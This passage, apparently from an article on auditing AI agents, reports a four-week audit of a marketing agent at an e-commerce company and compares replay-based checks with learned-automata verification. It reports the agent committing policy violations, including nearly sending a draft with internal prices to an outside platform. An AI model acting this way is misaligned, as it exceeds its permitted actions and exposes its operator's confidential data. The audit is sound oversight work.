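Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent in use at an e-commerce company. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of its workflows ended in a policy violation. However, the auditor reconstructed the state before each final action and found that a violation remained unblocked in 61% of risky runs. This figure, the residual risk, includes violations that had not yet caused harm, such as a draft with internal prices that the agent was about to send to an outside platform.

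Cong and colleagues replayed each flagged action in an isolated copy of the environment and counted it only if the replay produced a violation. Checking an action took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about $0.0028. The audit used recorded runs and did not block the live agent. It had a language model reconstruct the state and did not use a learned automaton.

Outside AI, engineers already use learned automata to check real products. Pellen and colleagues mention that they have been used to find bugs in implementations of major network protocols and to redesign embedded controllers. *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) combines learning with model checking to verify the security of communication protocols, with a car's electronic control unit as one case study. Such systems are easier to learn than a language-model agent because they usually have a fixed set of messages and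 a reliable reset.
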